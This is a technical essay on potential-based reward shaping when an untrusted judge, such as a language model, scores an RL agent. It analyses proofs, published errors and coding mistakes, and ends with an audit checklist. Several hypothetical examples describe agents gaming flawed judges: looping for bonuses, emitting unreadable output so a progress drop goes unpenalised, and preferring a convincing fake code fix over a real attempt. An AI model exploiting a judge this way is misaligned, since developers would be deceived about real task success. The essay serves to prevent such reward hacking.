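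Systematic differences between two scores of the same state do more damage. A judge might score a state at 0.7 as the result of a move and at 0.6 as the start of one. The agent then gains 0.1 for every state it passes through. With γ = 0.99, wandering forever earns about 9.9 points, far more than a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Scoring each state twice can therefore change the optimal policy even when no single score is badly wrong.

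Devlin and Kudenko tested their form with potentials that carried no useful information. Their agent had to cross a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 at the goal. Each time it entered a square, that square got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In a second version, the random potential ranged from 0 to the square's distance from the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. In both versions, over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, the agent still learned the 41-step route, but it took longer than an agent without shaping.

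Part of the delay may come from how such agents learn. A change in potential should shift all of a state's Q-values together, but the learner updates them one at a time. If a state's potential rises by 10, an action the agent tries afterwards can seem as much as 10 points worse than actions it last tried before the change. Devlin and Kudenko argue that these differences are temporary for a single agent, provided it keeps trying every action. It is less clear how fast a judge can change before it unsettles the learner. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of twelve families of methods, describes the relationship between the speed of change and the stability of learning as unresolved.

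The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Shaping still preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach. In a two-player coordination game, Devlin and Kudenko's agents found the best equilibrium less than 10% of the time without shaping and more often with random potentials. The random potentials happened to help in this game, but presumably they could also hurt.

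### An attempt to convert any bonus

Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted a method that would turn any bonus into a potential automatically. Call the judge's bonus B(s, a). While the agent learns its ordinary Q-values, it also learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), using −B as the reward. Once these have settled, they satisfy

Φ(s, a) = −B(s, a) + γE[Φ(s', a')],

which rearranges to

γE[Φ(s', a')] − Φ(s, a) = B(s, a).

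The left-hand side is the average added reward from using Φ as a potential. The agent therefore receives the judge's bonus on average, but in potential-based form. Because Φ depends on actions, the agent should need a correction when choosing between them. Harutyunyan and colleagues calculated this correction to be Φ₀(s, a), the value of Φ before any learning, so setting Φ to zero at the start would make the correction unnecessary.

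The method did well in their experiments. On a 20×20 grid with the goal in the bottom right-hand corner, the bonus rewarded every step to the right or down. Agents that received this bonus unconverted got worse over 100 episodes, because they found loops that earned it repeatedly. Agents with the converted bonus learned much faster than agents with no bonus. The method also performed best of the five tested at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

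But this success conflicts with Ng, Harada and Russell's converse. If the agent receives B on average at every step, the same behaviour is optimal as if the designer had added B directly, and adding most bonuses directly can change what is optimal.

Behboudian and colleagues, with Harutyunyan as a co-author, found the error. When the agent chooses an action at time t, the sum of its future added rewards starts at t, so the term left over is −Φ_t(s, a). Using Φ₀ instead is correct only for the first action. Once Φ has settled, it equals minus the total bonus the agent can expect, so subtracting it from the trusted Q-value adds the judge's entire bonus.

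The counterexample is a 2×2 grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.3. The judge gives a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, entering the goal earns 1. Stepping away, coming back and then entering earns 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3² × 1 = 1.09, and stepping back and forth forever earns about 1.10, so the bonus makes avoiding the goal slightly better than reaching it. In 50 runs, agents using the 2015 method failed to converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration at the start did not help. The earlier experiments had used only helpful advice, so this failure couldn't have shown up in them.

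Replacing Φ₀ with the current Φ_t fixes the proof, and agents with the corrected method learned the optimal policy despite the bad judge. But when the judge was good, they learned more slowly than unadvised agents. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to Φ becoming increasingly negative as the agent learns it from positive advice. The value the agent adds back is then lower than the older values that shaped its rewards, which discourages the recommended actions. Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged and gradually removes the judge's influence on the choice of action.

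### Judgements that depend on the past

A judge that reads a transcript scores the whole history so far. If the designer treats that history as the state, the score is an ordinary potential that doesn't depend on the agent's next action, so no new theorem is needed. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, go further and define potentials over what the agent has learned so far. They prove that such potentials resist reward hacking in ordinary reinforcement learning if they are bounded and monotonically increasing.

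Bonuses for individual steps are harder to convert. Intrinsic motivation, for example, rewards the agent for things like reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus for a given step shrinks each time the agent repeats that step, so it depends on the past. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts these rewards by giving the agent each bonus as usual, then subtracting them all at the last step of the episode.

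The subtraction at the last step has to allow for discounting. If the agent receives a bonus k steps before the last step, the code subtracts that bonus divided by γ^k. With γ = 0.9, for bonuses of 1 received three steps and two steps before the end, it subtracts 1.37 + 1.23, or about 2.61. Discounted back to the step of the first bonus, this is 0.729 × 2.61 = 1.9, exactly the discounted value of the two bonuses (1 + 0.9).

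At any point in the episode, every bonus the agent has yet to receive will be subtracted again by the end, so future bonuses add nothing to its return. The agent's return also includes the subtraction of bonuses from earlier steps, but its next action can't change that amount. This argument holds only if the episode ends and no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later.

The second condition rules out judges that score each step after reading the finished run. Suppose such a judge lowers its scores for the early steps if the run ends badly. Halfway through, the agent still faces a deduction that offsets the bonuses for its early steps, and it could shrink that deduction by ending the run badly. The bonuses and deductions still cancel over the whole run, but the agent's later choices no longer follow the trusted reward alone.

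*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) gives results for DoorKey-8×8, the task with a key and a locked door. The bonus shrank each time the agent revisited a position within an episode. In the table, "centred" means the code first subtracted the average bonus. Without this subtraction, the agent collects small gains along the way and then takes a large loss at the end, which can teach it that the goal is a bad place to be. The "Training" columns give the number of environment steps before the agent's performance settled.

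| Use of the bonus | Training, small bonus | Steps per episode, small bonus | Training, large bonus | Steps per episode, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95 million | 35.9 | Never settled | 634.8 |
| Added directly | 1.46 million | 37.3 | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 2.29 million | 37.1 | Never settled | 634.7 |
| Repaid at the end, centred | 1.67 million | 36.4 | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
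| Repaid after 10 steps, centred | 1.85 million | 36.8 | 1.19 million | 38.0 |

The experiments with the large bonus also used a higher discount factor, 0.995 instead of 0.99, which made the task harder even without a bonus. An agent that directly received the large bonus took 62 steps per episode, because it could earn more by delaying. Centred repayment brought this down to 51 steps, or 38 with the shorter delay. The optimal policy is the same under every repayment scheme, so the agent that averaged 51 steps had not learned it. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so small differences may not mean much.

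The version with a ten-step delay belongs to a wider family, in which the code must offset each bonus exactly once but may do so at any later time. Forbes and colleagues prove that this family includes every potential-based reward that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies. The delay matters because a bonus can guide the agent only until the agent learns that it will be offset. If the code offsets the bonus immediately, no bonus remains. A longer delay gives the bonus more influence, but also gives the agent more to unlearn.

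Long delays cause a second problem, because the deduction that cancels a bonus grows with the delay. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps before the end requires a deduction of about 23,000. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, where they tested agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with long episodes and very rare rewards. Agents whose bonuses were deducted at the end of the episode never scored a point. Deducting each bonus one step later worked best, but these agents still scored significantly lower than agents that kept the bonus, even though the conversion doesn't change what is optimal in theory.

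Forbes and colleagues therefore propose adjusting a bonus only when it would change the agent's preferences. The agent separately estimates its returns from the trusted reward and from the bonus. If an action looks worse than the current policy under the trusted reward, the code lowers its bonus until the action also looks worse overall. If the action looks at least as good, the code raises its bonus where necessary to keep it looking at least as good overall. A version that phased in these adjustments during training beat the unadjusted bonus over 20 runs (p = 0.038).

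These adjusted rewards are generally not potential-based. Like the penalty for "stay" in the three-state task, they are safe only because they fit the trusted reward. The proof assumes that the agent knows the true values of its actions under the trusted reward and that training ends in a stable policy. When rewards are rare, the first assumption fails for much of training. Until the agent finds some trusted reward, all actions may look equally good to it, and in that case the method never lowers a bonus. The method is therefore less suitable for an untrusted judge than storing a score and doing a subtraction.

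### Which judgements keep their content

A judgement can be put into that form if it is a forecast of the trusted reward. "This state is close to the goal" and "this action should work" are both forecasts that the agent's later rewards can correct. Such forecasts can be about states, actions or transcripts, and the judge can revise them, provided the code handles the leftover term properly.

Approval of an action for its own sake can't be put into this form. Suppose two programs pass the same tests and earn the same trusted reward, but the judge prefers the one with clear comments. A bonus added directly would break the tie, but a valid conversion can't, because that would change the set of optimal policies. The judge may still influence which program the agent settles on, since early encouragement can decide between equally good policies, but the reward gives the agent no incentive to stick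 with that program. Developers who want clear comments to count have to include them in the trusted reward.

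## Which mistakes break the guarantee?

Potential-based shaping takes about one line of code, but several plausible versions of that line change what is optimal. A correct version adds a state's discounted potential when the agent arrives and subtracts the same potential when the agent leaves. If these amounts don't cancel in the return, because they differ or one is missing, part of the judge's score stays in it. Summing the shaping rewards over a run shows how much remains.

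### Potentials at the end of a run

The proof by addition followed a run that never ends, so its last term, γ^T Φ(s_T), shrank to zero. Real training runs usually stop when the agent reaches a goal or fails. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens then. If a run has N steps and a trusted return of U, its return in training is

U + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

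The agent can't change Φ(s₀), but its actions affect where and when the run ends, so they affect γ^N Φ(s_N). In effect, the judge's score for the last state becomes an extra reward for ending there.

In Grześ's example, an agent chooses between two end states. One has a trusted reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. If the current state has a potential of 0, the first choice is worth 100 + 10γ in training and the second is worth 1,000γ. The agent therefore prefers the end state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

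The three-state task, with γ = 0.9, shows the same problem with smaller numbers. Suppose the judge gives the end state s₂ a potential of −2 and the other two states 0. Going forward twice now returns 0.9 + 0.81 × (−2) = −0.72. Going forward and then staying never reaches s₂, so it still returns −0.474 and becomes the best policy.

| Policy, starting in s₀ | Trusted return | Φ(s₂) = −2, run stops at s₂ | Φ(s₂) = −2, run continues in s₂ forever |
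|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, then forward | 0.9 | −0.72 | 0.9 |
| Forward, then stay | −0.474 | −0.474 | −0.474 |
| Always stay | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last column shows why the theorem still holds. Its standard version treats an end state as absorbing, so the agent stays there forever, receiving shaping rewards but no more trusted reward. Each further step in s₂ gives 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = 0.2. Discounted back to the start, these rewards add up to 0.81 × 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.62, exactly what the agent lost on entering s₂. Code that stops the run at s₂ leaves out these rewards, so the agent never recovers the loss.

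Setting the potential of the last state to zero has the same effect as simulating an endless wait. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping normally removes each potential at the next step, but there is no next step at the end of a run. The correct shaping reward on the last move is therefore −Φ(s), where s is the state the agent is leaving.

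Switching shaping off for the last move, so that the shaping reward is zero instead of −Φ(s), breaks the guarantee. The return then keeps γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)), the discounted score of the second-to-last state, and the agent can choose that state. Grześ suggested this change in earlier work, and his 2017 paper explains why it fails.

Restricting the judge to scores between 0 and 1 doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a coding agent can either attempt a difficult fix, which works 40% of the time and earns a trusted reward of 1 when it does, or write a convincing fake that never works. The judge gives a working fix a final score of 1, a failed attempt 0.1 and the fake 0.9. Without discounting, and ignoring the starting potential they share, attempting the fix is worth 0.4 × (1 + 1) + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.86 in training, which is less than the 0.9 for the fake.

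Giving every end state the same potential C is safe only in special cases. Grześ shows that it doesn't change the optimal policy if rewards are not discounted and every run ends, because every run's return then includes the same extra C. With discounting, the extra term for a run of N steps is γ^N C, so a positive C rewards the agent for finishing early and a negative C rewards it for delaying.

When several agents learn together, potentials at the end of a run can also create a new Nash equilibrium. Grześ uses a two-step game in which two agents jointly reach an outcome worth 10, 9 or −10. The outcome worth −10 isn't an equilibrium under the trusted reward. Without discounting, any potential above 20 on that outcome makes it the best one in training, and therefore an equilibrium.

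Some researchers keep the last potential on purpose. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) considers tasks where only the goal gives a reward. If the last potential is zero, all runs from the same start that miss the goal have the same return, however close they came. The paper therefore gives up the guarantee to speed up learning. That may be reasonable when the designer trusts the scores, but with an untrusted judge, the agent is rewarded for ending wherever the judge rates as close to the goal, even if the rating is wrong.

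### Time limits

Training code often stops a run after a fixed number of steps, even if the agent is still working. Grześ counts the state at the cutoff as a final state, so its potential must be zero in that run. If the agent passes through the same state in another run, the code can use the ordinary potential there.

This is right if the time limit belongs to the task. Sometimes the limit is only a convenience, and the designer wants the agent to act as if the task continued. Many learning algorithms then bootstrap, which means they use their current value estimates in place of the rewards they didn't observe. These estimates come from shaped rewards, so the estimated value of the cutoff state s_T is already lower by Φ(s_T). The code then has to keep γΦ(s_T) in the last shaping reward to cancel that reduction.

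The two choices therefore have to match. The table shows the error in the learner's target for the last step when they don't.

| Potential at the cutoff | Learner estimates rewards after the cutoff | Learner counts no rewards after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | No error | +γΦ(s_T) |
| Set to zero | −γΦ(s_T) | No error |

Both errors let the agent gain from the state it is in when time runs out: a highly rated state for the error at the top right, and a poorly rated one for the error at the bottom left.

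In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to score a robot's progress from 0 to 1 and used the scores as potentials. In their simulated experiments, they handled the end of a run consistently. Whether a run ends naturally or reaches the time limit, the code sets the next potential to zero and the learner counts no later rewards.

### A missing or mismatched discount

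Many programmers would naturally write a progress reward as Φ(s') − Φ(s), the new score minus the old one. This is correct when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, it can be split into two parts:

Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. The rest is a payment of (1 − γ)Φ(s') at every step, which adds up over an endless run to

(1 − γ) [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …].

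The agent therefore gets more reward by spending time in states that the judge rates highly. If it stays forever in a state with potential φ, the extra rewards have a discounted total of φ, whatever the value of γ. A γ closer to 1 makes each extra reward smaller but discounts later ones less.

In the three-state task, let the judge give the starting state a potential of 2 and the other states 0.

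| Policy, starting in s₀ | Trusted return | With γΦ(s') − Φ(s) | With Φ(s') − Φ(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, then forward | 0.9 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Forward, then stay | −0.474 | −2.474 | −1.526 |
| Always stay | −1 | −3 | −1 |

The correct form subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward for every step it stays in s₀. Without the discount, staying subtracts nothing while leaving subtracts 2, so never leaving becomes the best policy. The last potential is zero here, so this mistake is separate from ending a run with a nonzero potential.

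The correct shaping reward can be negative even when the agent makes progress. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises the judge's score from 0.800 to 0.805 earns 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.800, or about −0.003. A programmer may mistake this for a bug and be tempted to remove the discount. But an agent that waits at 0.800 loses 0.008 per step, so moving forward is still better.

In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same result for robots and warn that the undiscounted form rewards stagnation. When they removed policy-invariant shaping from their full method, average success on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%. They report that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stay there, as the derivation predicts.

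The undiscounted form is still in use. *Grana* (2026) rewards a robot with a discounted sum of undiscounted progress differences. Its progress scores supply the reward itself instead of supplementing a trusted one, so the theorem doesn't apply. The AI-written bonuses for DoorKey also lack the discount correction. Wang and colleagues add that even a bonus the agent can collect only once may change which runs it prefers.

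The shaping code can also include a discount but use the wrong value. If it uses a factor γ_F while the learner uses γ, each step leaves an extra (γ_F − γ)Φ(s') in the return. This can easily happen when someone changes the learner's discount from 0.99 to 0.995 and forgets to update the shaping code's separate copy. Each step then reduces the agent's reward by 0.005 times the new state's potential, which gives it a reason to avoid highly rated states.

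When an agent chooses k moves in one decision, the shaping reward for that decision should be γ^k Φ(s') − Φ(s), where s' is the state after all k moves. Nie and colleagues use this form with γ = 0.998 and up to five moves per decision. If they had used γ instead of γ^k, an agent that stayed forever in a state with potential 1 would have collected about 0.8 extra reward.

### Changing the reward after computing it

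A correct shaping reward can stop being potential-based if later code alters it, for example by clipping it to a fixed range. Suppose the judge's score rises from 0 to 1 in ten equal steps and then falls back to 0 in one step. Without discounting, the shaping rewards for this loop sum to zero. If the code clips each reward to between −0.5 and 0.5, the agent still gains 1 on the way up but loses only 0.5 on the way down, so it can earn 0.5 per lap. Removing negative shaping rewards altogether recreates the bicycle problem.

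A language model used as a judge also sometimes fails to output a valid score. If the code gives no shaping reward at such steps, the agent can avoid a loss by making the judge fail at the right moment. For example, an agent might write something unreadable just as its progress falls from 0.8 to 0.1. If shaping resumes from 0.1 at the next step, the agent is never penalized for the drop. The code should instead use the last valid score as the score of the new state. It then penalizes the drop as soon as the judge produces a valid score again, or at the end of the run, when it subtracts the stored score.

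Hounwanou and colleagues warn that the guarantee weakens if more than about 1% of scores are malformed or out of range. If the system uses a stored replacement for every invalid score, the guarantee no longer depends on how often scores are invalid, though a judge that often fails won't help the agent much.

Designers often reduce the weight of shaping as training goes on. A fixed weight is harmless because a potential multiplied by a constant is still a potential. But if the weight drops from α to α' between two steps of the same run, the code adds αγΦ(s') on arrival and subtracts only α'Φ(s') on departure. This leaves γ^(t+1)(α − α')Φ(s') in the return, where t is the step on which the agent arrived. Changing the weight only between runs avoids this.

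Many algorithms save past moves and learn from them repeatedly, but the judge may have changed since it scored them. Bahrpeyma points out that recomputing only the arrival score with the new judge breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both scores gives a valid shaping reward for the new potential, but the learner's target then changes with every update to the judge. Keeping both original scores preserves the rewards the agent received, but it mixes moves scored by different versions of the judge. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which choice works best.

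### Letting the judge decide what counts as success

The theorem preserves what is optimal under the trusted reward, so it helps only if the judge does not control that reward. Robo-Dopamine uses the correct discounted form, but it also uses the judge's progress score to detect success, giving the robot the reward of 1 for completing the task when the score reaches 0.95. Tan and colleagues did this so that robots could train without a person watching.

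The proof still shows that shaping leaves the optimal policies for this success reward unchanged. But if the judge gives an unfinished state a score of 0.96, the robot receives the full reward for reaching it, and no shaping reward can fix that. In the earlier notation, Opt(M) now depends on the judge. Tan and colleagues' judge correctly classified 167 of 180 robot runs by outcome, which was better than the general-purpose models they tested. The 13 errors matter more when a robot trains against the judge, because the robot can learn to seek out the states that cause them.

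### Two errors in a published proof and test

Hounwanou and colleagues argue that using a language model's progress scores as potentials leaves the optimal policies unchanged "regardless of how wrong" the scores are. This is true of potential-based shaping done correctly, but their paper departs from the correct form of shaping in two places.

The paper's check on the three-state task mistakenly gives the end state a nonzero potential. With a potential of 1 in every state, the best policy's reported training return is 0.71. With a potential of zero at the end, it would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The reported figure includes an extra γ² × 1 = 0.81 because the end state kept its potential of 1. The paper's proof covers endless runs, in which this term vanishes, but the runs in the example stop after two forward moves.

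The optimal policy stayed optimal in all four tests because none of them gave the end state a low enough potential. In this task, going forward remains optimal as long as the end state's potential is above about −1.7, so a potential of −2 would have revealed the mistake. The most hostile test gave a return of −5.05, which fits a potential of 10 for the starting state and 5 for the end state, though other pairs would fit too. A positive potential at the end rewards the agent for going forward, so a test like this can't reveal the mistake.

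Their full method scores progress between 0 and 1, so it would never produce −2. It could still go wrong in tasks that can end in several ways, such as the choice between the difficult fix and the fake one.

The other error concerns subgoals. In the full method, a language model first writes a plan, such as finding a key and then opening a door. It then scores how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal g. The potential Φ(s, g) therefore depends on both the state and the subgoal. Hounwanou and colleagues define the shaping reward as

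γΦ(s', g) − Φ(s, g),

with the same subgoal in both terms. Their algorithm computes this reward before it checks whether to switch to a new subgoal.

Suppose the agent arrives in s' at step t and the subgoal then changes. The code has added γ^(t+1) Φ(s', old) to the return. At the next step it subtracts γ^(t+1) Φ(s', new). Each switch therefore leaves

γ^(t+1) [Φ(s', old) − Φ(s', new)]

in the return. An agent that has just completed a subgoal usually has a score near 1 for the old one and near 0 for the new one, so it keeps a bonus of nearly 1 before discounting. When Hounwanou and colleagues tested their planner on 20 tasks, its plans had eight subgoals on average, and about five of those matched nothing in the human-written plans. Completing eight subgoals involves seven switches. The agent could thus earn several points for following an unnecessary plan, compared with perhaps 1 for finishing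 the task.

The agent may not even need to complete a subgoal, because the algorithm can also request a new plan when the agent has spent too long on the current one. Suppose the agent raises its score to 0.8, waits for a new subgoal that starts at 0.1, and repeats this every 20 steps. Each switch leaves the agent with 0.7 of extra reward before discounting. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is about 3.1 if the agent continues forever. A policy that never finishes the task could therefore earn more than one that does.

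The repair is to use

γΦ(s', g') − Φ(s, g),

where g' is the subgoal in force after the agent arrives and the planner has made any changes. The code then adds and subtracts the same number, Φ(s', g'), and nothing remains from the switch. In their algorithm, this means moving the shaping calculation below the steps that update the subgoal. Their proof in fact needs this version, since it assumes that only the first and last potentials remain in the return.

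Their larger experiment couldn't have exposed either error because it ran without shaping. The agent also completed no subgoals in the three runs, because the completion check didn't recognise the planner's wording. The three-state task has no subgoals.

### Checking an implementation

You can detect most of these mistakes by adding up the discounted shaping rewards for each complete run and comparing the total with −Φ(s₀). The two should agree except for rounding, however bad the judge is. If the learner estimates rewards after a time limit, the total for a run that reaches the limit after T steps should be γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

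A fuller audit would include these steps:

1. Log the shaping reward separately from the trusted reward, exactly as the learner receives it, and run the sum on those logs. This also catches clipping and skipped steps. Normalisation in language-model training needs its own check.
2. Replace the judge's score for a final state with −1,000. No reward in training should change.
3. At time limits, check that the code keeps the last potential only if the learner estimates later rewards.
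4. Make the shaping code read γ from the learner's settings, and use γ^k when one decision covers k moves.
5. When the agent arrives in a state, update everything else the judge sees, such as the subgoal, before asking for the score. Reuse that score on departure.
6. Replace the judge with one that gives random scores and replay some recorded runs. The trusted rewards and the points at which runs end should stay the same.
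7. Solve a small task exactly, with and without shaping, and compare all the optimal policies, including ties. Bahrpeyma recommends testing deliberately misleading signals and looking for profitable loops and rewards that leak through end states. The test scores should therefore include large negative values at the end of a run, and the task should have at least two endings and a loop.

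## Why is shaping the same as choosing starting values?

Over a complete run, correctly coded shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. They can still speed up learning because the agent updates its estimates after every move, before the potentials have cancelled. Wiewiora showed that a learner that receives potential-based shaping behaves just like one that receives no shaping but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates.

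### Two learners with the same experience

Q-learning, the algorithm in Wiewiora's proof, keeps a table with one estimate Q(s, a) for each action in each state. After a move from s to s' with reward r, it computes the error

δ = r + γ max over a' of Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

and adds αδ to Q(s, a), where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1.

One such learner, the shaped learner, starts from a table Q₀(s, a), often all zeros, and receives r + F for each move. Another, the preset learner, starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only r. If both learn from the same sequence of moves, every update changes both tables by the same amount.

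The proof is by induction. At the start, the preset learner's estimates exceed the shaped learner's by exactly Φ(s). Suppose this is still true after some number of updates. On the next move, the preset learner's error is

r + γ max over a' of [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)],

where Q is the shaped learner's table. Since Φ(s') is the same for every a', it can move outside the maximum, which gives

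r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max over a' of Q(s', a') − Q(s, a).

This is the shaped learner's error, because γΦ(s') − Φ(s) is the shaping reward. Both learners add α times the same number, so the gap remains Φ(s) after this update and every later one.

We can check the equivalence numerically on the three-state task from earlier, with γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and the very bad judge. The judge scores the starting state s₀ at 10, the middle state s₁ at −20 and the end state at 0. The shaped learner starts with zeros, and the preset learner starts with the judge's scores.

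| Move | Shaped learner's reward | Preset learner's reward | Error for both | Shaped learner's new estimate | Preset learner's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward from s₀ | −28 | 0 | −28 | −14 | −4 |
| Forward from s₁ | 21 | 1 | 21 | 10.5 | −9.5 |
| Forward from s₀ again | −28 | 0 | −4.55 | −16.275 | −6.275 |

In the last row, the shaped learner computes −28 + 0.9 × 10.5 + 14, and the preset learner computes 0 + 0.9 × (−9.5) + 4. Both equal −4.55, so the preset learner's estimates stay 10 higher than the shaped learner's in s₀ and 20 lower in s₁.

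Wiewiora's second theorem shows that the learners also act alike, provided their choices depend only on the differences between Q-values in the same state. This condition holds for the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimate; for ε-greedy, which does the same but picks a random action a fraction ε of the time; and for softmax, which gives actions probabilities that grow exponentially with their estimates. It fails for a rule that chooses actions in proportion to their Q-values. With estimates of 1 and 3, such a rule would take the better action 75% of the time, but with 11 and 13, it would do so only 54% of the time.

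The result extends to Sarsa and other algorithms that learn from the difference between successive estimates. *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) repeats the proof for tasks in which the reward and the potential also depend on a goal. The paper notes that this proof doesn't establish policy invariance for the method used to train its web agent.

### The judge's score as a first guess

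A fixed judge therefore gives the agent a first guess at the return from each state. Tabular Q-learning reaches the optimal values from any starting point if it keeps trying every action and reduces its learning rate suitably, so experience eventually corrects even a very bad guess. The equivalence also limits how much a good judge can help, because a tabular learner gains no more from any number of shaping rewards than it would from one number per state at the start.

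Wiewiora therefore recommends that, when the states are discrete, designers set the table's starting values instead of changing the reward. The program could get a score from the judge only when a state first appears. This would also avoid most of the coding mistakes described above, since nothing would have to cancel later.

Giving an end state a nonzero potential, one of those mistakes, corresponds to giving it a nonzero starting value. The agent never acts in an end state, so it never corrects the judge's guess at that value.

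The equivalence also needs a fixed potential. If the judge's scores change during training, no single set of starting values reproduces the learning process.

Correcting a bad starting value can take many steps. After the first run in the table above, the preset learner values "forward" in s₀ at −4 and "stay" at 10. Each time it stays, its estimate for "stay" falls towards −1, the true return from staying forever, so it never reaches −4. A purely greedy agent would therefore never go forward again, even though the optimal policy is unchanged. An ε-greedy agent with two actions and ε = 0.1 goes forward by chance about once in 20 steps. After five more forward moves, or about 100 steps in s₀, it values "forward" at about −0.7 and starts to prefer it. An agent without the judge starts both estimates at zero and finds "stay" worse after trying it once.

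### Optimism and pessimism

The general level of the starting values matters as well as their order. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, analysed an agent that starts with the same estimate Q_i everywhere and receives a reward r for each move that doesn't reach the goal. The first such update changes an estimate by

α[r − (1 − γ)Q_i].

The starting values are optimistic if Q_i is above r/(1 − γ), the return from receiving r forever. Each action the agent tries then looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it explores systematically. If Q_i is below r/(1 − γ), the actions it has tried look better, so it repeats them, which Matignon and colleagues call "moving round in circles". If Q_i equals r/(1 − γ), the agent wanders at random until it finds the goal.

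Matignon and colleagues tested this in a 20×20 maze where moves went in the intended direction 60% of the time. Optimistic agents found the goal sooner in the first trials, but later took more steps to reach it because they were still exploring. The paper shows no results for pessimistic agents, which took too long to reach the goal.

Random wandering can be very slow. In a corridor where one of the two actions moves the agent forward and the other returns it to the start, an agent choosing at random takes about 2.1 million moves on average to get through 20 squares, and each extra square roughly doubles this.

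Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing the starting values, or penalizing each action, makes the search tractable. Researchers had thought such exponential search times were unavoidable for simple learners without prior knowledge. An earlier paper by Koenig and Simmons, *Exploration with and without a Map*, bounds the search time for deterministic tasks where every state is reachable from every other. If all estimates start at zero and each move gives a reward of −1, Q-learning reaches a goal within a number of moves that grows at most as the cube of the number of states. Zero is optimistic here because every true value outside the goal is negative. No algorithm that starts without knowing what its actions do has a better worst-case growth rate.

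Penalizing each action is closely related to raising the starting values. Under shaping, a constant potential c on all states except the end states, where it is zero, lowers the reward by (1 − γ)c on every move before the last, so a potential of 1/(1 − γ) lowers it by 1. By Wiewiora's theorem, this is the same as starting every estimate 1/(1 − γ) higher. Shaping differs from a plain penalty of 1 per move only on the last move, when it subtracts the full 1/(1 − γ).

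Starting values that are far too high also waste time, because the agent needs a long time to correct them (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008, *The Many Faces of Optimism*). Still, a judge's underestimates are harder to correct than its overestimates. The agent visits a state the judge overrates and discovers the error, but it avoids an underrated state and so collects little of the experience that would correct the score.

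Matignon and colleagues also tried starting values that rose smoothly to a peak at the goal, ignoring the walls. The agent learned much faster, and it suffered no lasting harm where those values were wrong. A reward for closeness to the goal, however, eventually trapped the agent in dead ends.

### Why a perfect judge can still fail to help

A learner's effective starting value is its own initial estimate plus the judge's potential, so good advice can fail to help when the two are mismatched. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, by Müller and Kudenko, demonstrates this with agents trained on a 25×25 grid. The potential was the true optimal value function V*, so correct moves earned 0 and mistakes earned negative rewards.

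Agents that started all their estimates at 1 or at −1 still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. With a start of 1, every action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated, so it has to test them all repeatedly. With a start of −1, a slightly wrong move can look better than the untried correct one, so the agent keeps repeating the wrong move. Agents that started at 0 learned quickly but took a long time to settle, because they couldn't distinguish correct moves from untried ones. Starting just below the value of a correct move solved this.

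For the first update to raise an estimate, the total reward for the move has to exceed (1 − γ)Q_init, where Q_init is the learner's own starting estimate. Ideally, moves to higher-scored states would pass this test, and moves to lower-scored states or staying put would fail it. Müller and Kudenko propose adding a constant to the potential of every state except the end states:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1).

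This adds b to the shaping reward for every move except the last. They recommend b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r, where r is the ordinary reward per step. With this b, the effective starting value becomes Φ(s) + r/(1 − γ), which is Matignon and colleagues' dividing line plus the judge's score. The agent therefore has no general tendency to explore or to repeat itself, and only the judge's scores guide its first choices.

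The scale of the potential matters too, and a shift can't correct it. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, and the estimates start at zero. The last move earns 1 − Φ(s) in training, so a first success raises the agent's estimate only if Φ(s) is below 1. If the judge scores states from 0 to 10 and gives 9 to the state next to the goal, reaching the goal for the first time earns −8. The agent then becomes less likely to repeat the move that completes the task, until it has learned that the alternatives are worse.

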